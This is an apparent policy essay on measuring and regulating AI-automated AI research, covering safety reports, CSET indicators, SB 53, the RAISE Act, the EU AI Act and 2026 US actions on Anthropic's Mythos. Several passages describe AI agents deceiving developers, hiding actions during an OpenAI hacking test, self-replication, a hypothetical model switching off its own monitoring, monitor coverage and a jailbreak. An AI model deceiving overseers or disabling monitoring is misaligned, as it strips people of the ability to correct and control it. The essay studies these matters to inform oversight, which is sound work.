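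Some experts expected AI to advance slowly, some rapidly and some extremely rapidly. According to the assessment, AI was unlikely to develop the abilities needed to escape human control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid. One of those abilities was developing better AI systems. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the chance was modest but worth attention because the harm could be so great. The assessment called for independent evidence on this risk, because companies' economic incentives might bias their findings about their own systems.

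The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) contains stronger evidence on coding. It reported that AI could now succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person over two hours, compared with 18 minutes a year earlier. The best models solved more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from almost none at the start of 2024.

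Some of that improvement may have been memorization, since in one analysis up to 35% of the models' text matched the benchmark problems word for word. On another coding test, designed to avoid this problem, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. The assessment concluded that AI systems in science remained "complements to, rather than replacements for, human researchers". In the same month, Altman set his March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher. The November update covered safeguards and risk management.

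The February 2026 report has the fullest discussion and includes probabilities. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. Forecasters put the chance at 18% when asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues don't say which group gave this answer, but it was presumably the superforecasters, since the AI experts had already given 20% without that assumption.

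If so, the superforecasters thought that even very capable automated researchers probably wouldn't triple the pace of progress. The report suggests this could be because researchers often have unclear goals and can take a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model. Both problems would limit even a lab with very fast AI programmers. But the report also says that if every advance that sped up research made the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years.

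The International AI Safety Report called the evidence on automation mixed, again citing the RE-Bench result. It also cited a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. The study is another reason to be careful with staff polls like Anthropic's, though its programmers used older tools.

The report also contains four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. AI progress stalls in one, slows in another and continues at its recent pace in a third. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks, partly because AI coding assistants contribute more and more to building AI. The OECD compared the first scenario to passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then leveled off, and the fourth to DNA sequencing, which improved faster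 and faster after 2000. It considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities.

By then AI tools had become a routine part of AI development, but the report still described "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI automates its own research. Knowledge of what AI could do had grown a lot in 13 months, but there was very little new evidence on how much it would speed up progress.

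### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm.

Automated research makes waiting riskier, because the acceleration a government is waiting to measure would also leave it less time to respond. If progress had tripled in speed, as in the forecasters' question, and a law took two years to pass and enforce, AI would advance as far in that time as it used to in six years. But acting early could also do harm. A strict limit on research computing, for example, would hold back useful work for little benefit if slow experiments were going to prevent an intelligence explosion anyway.

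Bengio and colleagues describe some partial solutions. A government or company can decide in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, so that it doesn't have to guess or hold a long debate before acting. It can also require developers to show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. This requirement would not cover research done with unreleased models.

The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because some measures produce evidence. One, which METR had suggested, is to ask developers how much of their research they have automated. The assessment could point out that such data were missing, but its own rules prevented it from recommending a law to obtain them.

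### The UK institute's measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute helps run the report's secretariat and also tests models. In August 2024, it published interviews it had funded, in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI researchers how they expected their work to be automated and how to test for that automation.

The institute was slower to publish its own results. It had tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023 but had mostly shared the results with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. In the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), officials said they wanted to cut through hype and misinformation.

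The areas they listed were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people. AI research was not a separate category, so the published results are only indirect evidence about it. The most useful result is AISI's finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete alone had doubled every eight months, reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks. AISI and METR measured different skills and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the trend is specific to METR's tasks.

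The institute also reported that models had improved on tests of self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself onto other computers. It had released a set of such tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. Self-replication differs from recursive self-improvement because a copy of a model is no more capable than the original. A model could have either the ability to copy itself or the ability to do research without the other. The two would be most dangerous together, because a model that had escaped its developer's control could then build better versions of itself.

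The institute can test things that outsiders can't easily check, and it can publish without first getting comments from the nominees of 30 countries. But its tests measure what a model can do, so the institute would need a company's own records to find out how much of the company's research AI already does.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created another scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), its mandate is strictly scientific and non-political, and includes recording where scientists disagree. Shein (2026) reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries.

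On 1 July, the United Nations (2026) announced the panel's central warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Automated research could widen that gap unless AI sped up work on safeguards as much as it sped up everything else. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

Shein called it a "startling conclusion" that nobody could guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Bengio and colleagues had already written in May 2024 that no technique offered quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced AI. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, though they can estimate that risk much better than anyone can estimate the risk from AI.

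The panel also described an evidence dilemma. According to a summary quoted in beSpacific's *UN*, policymakers need science to guide their rules on AI, but if they wait for conclusive findings, they may miss their chance to prevent harm. That version stresses the danger of waiting but omits the danger of adopting bad rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further at the launch, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was his own political judgment, which the panel could not have made under its non-political mandate.

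The two bodies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people worked on each. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) shows. At least one other panel member, the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir, also advises on the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's other project. The panel has a broader membership and remit, but it is not an independent check on the report.

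### What governments did with the findings

Bengio's team timed its interim report for the Seoul summit, its first full report for Paris and its second for India. In a joint foreword to the January 2025 report, the British and French technology ministers wrote that it "lays the foundation for important discussions" in Paris. The next month Vance told the Paris summit he had not come to talk about AI safety.

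Von der Leyen's forecast is a clearer case of a government neglecting the findings. An official from the EU's AI Office sat on the expert panel, so the Commission had easy access to the report, in which experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid. The report would have supported her careful wording in Paris, but not her budget speech in May. The scientists who protested in November wanted impartial evidence of the kind the Commission had already helped to produce.

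The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the India summit in February 2026 would showcase the second report. His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. He also argued that safety in poorer countries depended on fair access to data and computing power. An if-then commitment could cover a model's ability to do AI research, but he didn't suggest one that did. No minister who wrote a foreword to any of the three main editions mentioned automated AI research. Judging by the forewords, ministers valued the report more as a sign of international cooperation than for any particular finding.

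### Trust and delay

The report's main strength is that people with very different views of AI worked on it. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that people will lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts predictions of sudden change. They don't have to endorse every sentence, but when such a group reports "little expert consensus" on how fast AI will advance, officials have good reason to distrust anyone who treats the question as settled, including Sacks, who had dismissed a rapid takeoff.

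A statement that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid is too vague to turn out false, and it gives officials little help in choosing a policy. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticizes the first full report for concentrating on technical ways of reducing risk. This matters for automated research because its safety depends partly on how a company organizes and supervises the work. The 2026 edition has more on institutions and on society's ability to recover from harm.

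The other drawback is delay. Work on the January 2025 report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He also wrote that it had become more important to understand how developers' own use of AI might speed up AI development.

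The second report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the figures Anthropic published in 2026. Its forecasts were also soon outdated. Experts gave even odds that AI would score 75% on a set of difficult mathematics problems by 2030, but by September 2026 AI was solving major open problems, which are far harder. The report also projected that, if the trend in software tasks continued, AI would handle tasks lasting several days by 2030 with an 80% success rate. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its research intern could already do some research tasks of that length, though it did not claim an 80% success rate.

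Independent experts can be wrong too, and they underestimated AI in mathematics. Their advantage over the companies is that they have less reason to exaggerate, and that they publish their methods and disagreements so that others can find mistakes.

Bengio's team started the shorter updates because, he wrote, important changes could happen within months or even weeks. The October 2025 update still included figures from August. The UK institute doesn't need international agreement to publish test results, so it could release its own every few months, including results from tests of AI research. The full report could then give more space to why experts draw different conclusions from the same results.

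## Rules that make companies report on AI used inside the lab

Unlike a scientific panel, a law can make a company hand over data on automated research. By the end of 2025, California, New York and the European Union had laws on frontier developers. Most duties in these laws begin when a company releases a model, so they may not cover research done with a model the company uses only internally.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, is hard to observe from outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that once a model is on the market, users report faults, researchers analyze it and competitors study it. None of them can examine a model that only employees use. The internal version may also be riskier. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal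 model may be able to edit the company's code or start training runs. Regulators of other dangerous technologies step in earlier. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit detailed plans before they begin trials.

### The Georgetown workshop

In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. People from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society spent a day and a half discussing how far automation might go and what signs would reveal it. What they said convinced CSET that the companies' heavy use of AI in research was real and "not merely marketing hype". One employee of a frontier developer had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

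Participants with strong opinions about the future mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. CSET traced the disagreement to different assumptions about how research works, and described four possibilities:

- **Explosion.** AI makes research perhaps 20% faster at first, then ten times, then a hundred times, because faster progress soon removes whatever was holding it back.
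- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the research, but the discoveries it makes are not enough to keep the improvement going.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to think up new research programs or operate the data centers, so they set the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** AI keeps taking over tasks, but researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do.

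AI's share of today's tasks rises for a while in all four, so a rising share does little to show which one is happening. The two camps can also explain away each other's evidence. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, while someone who expects fast progress might blame the software that connects the model to the computer. If AI then automates many more tasks, the skeptic can reply that those were the easy ones, with clear instructions and easily checked results.

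The camps also disagreed about what would happen outside the lab. Some participants thought an AI good enough to automate AI research would quickly master other fields. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, for each field. If the second group is right, governments will have some time to respond after AI research is automated and before the effects spread.

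Even so, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing. This agreement carries some weight because the participants included both Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which expects rapid change, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI is a "normal technology". They may still have differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion was.

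### What a government could measure

CSET proposed three kinds of indicators. One kind, tests of general ability, could track whether models can finish very long tasks, handle vague instructions and learn new skills as they work. Another, benchmarks of AI research, could cover engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. CSET knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy, the skills that full automation would need most.

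The third source is the companies' own records. They could show whom a developer hires, the size of the tasks it gives to AI, how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one, and how it divides its spending between staff, computing and AI agents. They could also show how much computing the company needs to train a model to a fixed standard, which falls as research succeeds. Such records describe what is really happening, but they may lag behind events, and companies may not want to share them.

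CSET found that outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish. Companies had little reason to collect data that was harder to gather, and some of the data they did collect was commercially sensitive. They might also publish selectively to attract investors. Selective publication matters most for a government weighing a forecast, because even accurate figures can mislead if the company chooses which ones to release.

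*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed further measures, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the people in charge of them. The measures were also meant to show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. One measure, the share of research spending that goes to capital, is similar to one that METR had recommended to the White House a year earlier, the ratio of computing to labor.

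By November 2026 some of the figures that companies published were becoming less informative. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic. That share can't rise much further, and the number of agent days can keep growing without showing how much the agents accomplish.

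Pistillo and his colleagues at Apollo Research suggested measuring whether people could still catch an AI system's mistakes. A company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays.

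Another proposed measure is how long people take to stop a problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Other proposed measures include how much computing power agents can use for experiments without permission, which decisions the company reserves for people, and how often those people reject bad proposals planted as a test.

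Most of these measures would be informative whichever of CSET's four possibilities proved right. For example, if reviewers miss half the planted flaws, the company has a problem even if progress is slow.

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, but Claude does that work under human supervision. The summary by Pistillo and colleagues goes too far in taking this figure to mean that AI agents are increasingly making high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. They acknowledge later that people still make the major decisions. Apollo has an interest in more outside testing, since it has already tested monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a reason to have others design some of the tests, but it doesn't weaken the case for planting flaws.

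### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall on "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Both thresholds apply whether or not the developer has released the model.

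A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The act does not define "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when it has moved from experimenting with a model to relying on it.

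Before deploying a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. "Deploy" means making the model available to someone outside the company, so a model used only internally does not require this report.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

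The definition of catastrophic risk limits what these summaries have to contain. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Automating research is not on the list, so a company could summarize its assessments accurately without mentioning that AI does most of its research.

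Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of incident that could easily occur inside a lab is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The act exempts deception during evaluations designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test had tried to hide what they were doing, but the test was meant to measure their hacking skills, so the exemption probably would not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the deception had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

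The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents if they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a serious danger. An ordinary researcher might be the first to notice that a model had taken over the team's work, but would probably not be protected. Other employees can report violations of the act under an older whistleblower law, but automating research does not violate the act.

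California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this rule would rarely apply to a forecast of when AI will automate research. An earlier draft, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final act does not require them.

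### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the text with rules modeled on California's. The new rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

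The final text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical incidents. It also requires a public framework and quarterly summaries on internal use. A company that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it only has to inform the state.

New York gives companies less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred, or have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The fines are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the final act does not protect whistleblowers or require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

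Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, so the state at least knows whom to ask. Kwon and Casper note that California has no such register. But New York's statement doesn't have to list the company's internal models, and the act doesn't apply to a model that a company develops and runs entirely in other states.

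New York's most useful provision for tracking automated research may be the general one that lets the office write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might therefore be able to ask companies for CSET's or Apollo's indicators without a new law, although a company could challenge that reading of the act in court.

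### The EU's AI Act

It is disputed whether the European Union's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The act's duties for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, apply when a company places a model on the market, which seems to exclude models it only uses internally. Kwon and Casper still think the act covers most internal use. It defines "putting into service" to include a developer's "own use" of an AI system. Under one of its recitals, which are explanatory notes, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. A research agent connected to a company's code and chips would probably be such a system.

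The act exempts research and development done before a system goes into service, and systems built only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt that either exemption would protect a company that used AI to develop its next commercial model. But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the question open. Geography may be an even bigger obstacle to applying the act. CSET warned that it may not cover internal use outside the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

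Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they don't have to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results until they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper expect that, for internal models, regulators will receive mainly a general description of the company's safety process.

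This seems hard to reconcile with their broad reading of the act. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer would seem to owe the detailed report too. A court or the Commission would have to settle the point. CSET found that the Code, like SB 53, did little to reveal the indicators of automated research that CSET's workshop had identified.

### A model that never leaves the lab

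Suppose that a large developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris trains a model in early 2027. By March the model does most of the company's research, and the company decides never to release it. In September it deceives the safety team and switches off its own monitoring. These are the main things the authorities would learn:

| Event | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
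| March: the model takes over most research | Nothing specific to the model | Nothing specific to the model | Possibly a general account of the safety process, if the Paris office uses the model |
| June: three months of internal use | A confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment | The same | No quarterly summary |
| September: the model switches off its monitoring | A report within 15 days of discovery, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | A report within 72 hours, on the same condition | A report, if the event counts as a serious incident |

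By June, two state offices might know that the company had assessed the dangers of an internal model, but not that the model was doing most of the research, since neither law requires the company to report that. A careful company might report it anyway, but the offices could not independently check.

The public would learn even less. The company's website would describe its safety process in general terms. In January 2028 both states would publish anonymized, combined information about the incidents they had reviewed, so a reader might learn that a model had deceived its developer, but not which one. SB 53 would protect a safety team member in San Francisco who became alarmed in April and warned the attorney general, but the RAISE Act would not protect a colleague in New York who did the same.

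Quarterly reports could also miss important changes. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. If the company treats each change as too small to matter, the state might not find out how much the model had changed until the next summary, if then.

### Compliance in 2026

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, an AI safety group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to follow its own safety framework. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball declined to judge the allegation because he was advising an organization writing a report on how the law was working. He argued that the dispute showed that the law gave no one the authority to check whether companies were keeping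 their promises. He compared this to making public companies publish their accounts without requiring an audit.

Ball wanted private organizations to do the checking, under federal oversight. He disclosed that he was affiliated with Fathom, a group that promotes this idea, and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup. The comparison with auditing is still good. It applies even more to the quarterly summaries, because the public never sees them, while outsiders can compare a published framework with what a company appears to have done.

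California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The act concerns "independent verification organizations", which a California State Assembly analysis describes as super-auditors that can judge whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements. Fathom sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

Most of what the public learned about automated research in 2026 came from voluntary disclosures. Anthropic reported in August that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time. Its monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people on its safety review team read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculated that the team saw no more than about one in a million of the agents' transcripts. Their estimate excludes engineers who check their own agents' work,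 but it shows how much the company relies on AI to supervise its agents.

Anthropic also let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal use of AI had probably contributed. This measure is more informative than counting code or agents, though research also includes a lot of work that nobody can specify well.

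Pistillo and colleagues called it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but said that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing Anthropic devoted to safety was also dropped partway through. METR may have seen good evidence for its conclusion, but a government official reading the public version has to take much of it on trust. If a law gave inspectors the right to see the same records, they would not need the company's permission.

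### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies worry about trade secrets, since a rival could learn from how a developer uses AI in its research. SB 53 lets them redact published documents if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. CSET suggested giving the government detailed reports and the public a more general version. The worry is weaker for simple indicators. For example, a rival learns little about Anthropic's methods from knowing that Claude leads 26% of the work, a figure Anthropic chose to publish.

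Security is a better reason for confidentiality. A state office that collected reports from every frontier developer would attract spies, and a list of the flaws that monitors had missed would help anyone trying to get past them. Both states' laws restrict which officials can read the internal-use summaries. Regulators could reduce the risk further by collecting totals and rates, and inspecting the sensitive details at the company.

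Companies could also game the measures. If regulators tracked the share of research that AI leads, a developer could have an employee approve each step and call the work a collaboration. Planted flaws are harder to game because the reviewers don't know where they are, but a company that designs its own can make them easy to find, so outsiders should design at least some of them. Even then the results would probably be too optimistic, since people and AI models both behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

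A legal duty to report could also leave the government knowing less. Some workshop participants who had worked in government told CSET that companies were willing to share information informally. A strict rule might give company lawyers more control over what the government hears, and a fixed list of indicators would soon be out of date. New York can change its reporting rules, which partly solves the problem of outdated indicators. The problem of lawyers' control is harder to solve, but informal sharing, like voluntary publication, also lets the company decide what to leave out.

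People at the companies have supported more reporting. Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Bengio, Hinton, Hammond and others. They found that existing laws either did not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or did not specify which indicators to report. They urged governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors. Clark and Pachocki know what such reports would cost and reveal, though they do not necessarily speak for their employers.

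### California's plans for stricter rules

On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November the agencies recommended, among other things, that companies be made to report how much of their research they had automated, similar to what Anthropic already published. This would fill the largest gap in SB 53.

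The agencies also proposed independent oversight, enforceable safety standards and the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the recommendations included a ban on recursive self-improvement. To enforce such a ban, the state would have to define how much human involvement in AI research a company needs to comply, and then find out how much the company has. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, promised to move quickly on legislation.

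## How the White House came to control model releases in 2026

Although the federal government had no law like California's or New York's in 2026, it gained more practical control over frontier models than either state between April and July. It gained this control because Anthropic and OpenAI held back their most powerful models when officials told or asked them to. This began with a model that was unusually good at hacking.

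On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could beat human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It limited the model to selected customers. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) reports that earlier models could find flaws but struggled to tell whether an attacker could use them, while Mythos could combine several unknown flaws into a single attack. Anthropic brought companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase into an effort to secure critical software before attackers had similar tools.

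Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones, able to exploit systems with weak security. The institute's claim was narrower than Anthropic's, but it had no commercial interest in the model. Even David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, thought the danger was "more on the real side" than part of Anthropic's "Chicken Little routine". He reasoned that as models get better at coding, they also get better at finding bugs and turning them into attacks.

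Mythos quickly changed the administration's dealings with Anthropic. In February, during a dispute over military use of Claude, Trump had written that the government would "not do business with them again". By 17 April his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was preparing to meet Dario Amodei. Contact had reopened partly because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

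The White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yet tests by OpenAI and the British institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos.

### The order Trump postponed

In May officials drafted an executive order under which developers could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing 90 days before release. The Treasury would run the program with help from the security agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May, then called it off that day. "I didn't like certain aspects of it", he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

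Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump to object. According to Kahn's summary of Politico's account, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced AI, made similar calls.

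The lobbying fits Trump's stated reason, but he may have had others. Amodei, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman had all said they could not attend the ceremony, and SiliconANGLE reported that this contributed to the decision. Trump's advisers also disagreed publicly. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, had suggested reviewing AI models much like the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Wiles responded that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

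### The order he signed

On 2 June Trump signed a softer version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It cut the 90 days to at most 30 and ruled out using its provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for new models.

The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next.

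The order has no provision on AI research automation. It is narrower than Trump's own 2025 action plan, which also had federal testers look at biological and chemical weapons, and narrower than Biden's 2024 memorandum, which listed the ability to build other dangerous models.

### Sacks's reply to Anthropic's warning

Anthropic published its report on recursive self-improvement two days later. Sacks, whom SiliconANGLE (2026) described as an informal adviser to Trump, wrote on X that the company compared its technology to nuclear weapons, threatened half of white-collar jobs and warned that self-improvement could end humanity, only to "then race ahead anyway" (quoted in Outlook Business). The timing made the charge easier to believe. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and filed that week to list its shares, according to SiliconANGLE.

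The company had already explained why it would not stop alone. When it loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that halting training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune (2026)). The June report similarly argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to take part.

This answer is coherent, because if one company withdrew, that might change who leads the field more than how fast it advances. But every developer can give the same reason for continuing, and Anthropic's progress is one reason its rivals are racing. Sacks had identified a real tension in Anthropic's position but, as in 2025, had not shown that the company's forecast was wrong.

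Gordon Goldstein took the opposite view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He thought Anthropic was right to warn people and had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. But he misread one of Anthropic's main figures, writing that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than 11 months earlier. The test had measured how much Claude could speed up code for training a small AI system. He also expected innovation to take seconds instead of months, without accounting for the time experiments take on real chips.

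### The directive of 12 June

That same month Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest model for general use, with extra safeguards. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, remained limited to selected organizations. On 12 June, days after Fable's launch, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

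The Commerce Department acted under its power to control exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular product now needs an export license. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but the bureau does not need their approval to send a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

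The government never made its evidence public, and accounts of the trigger differ. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. This one mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

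White House officials cited a jailbreak that Amazon had found, though in their account it affected Mythos. They also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). If that suspicion was correct, the government had a stronger reason to act than the jailbreak Anthropic described. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call", he told the committee, and he said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had assessed the risk.

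More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Anthropic's competitor Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of the signers wanted to use the models themselves, but their point was sound, because a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair the software.

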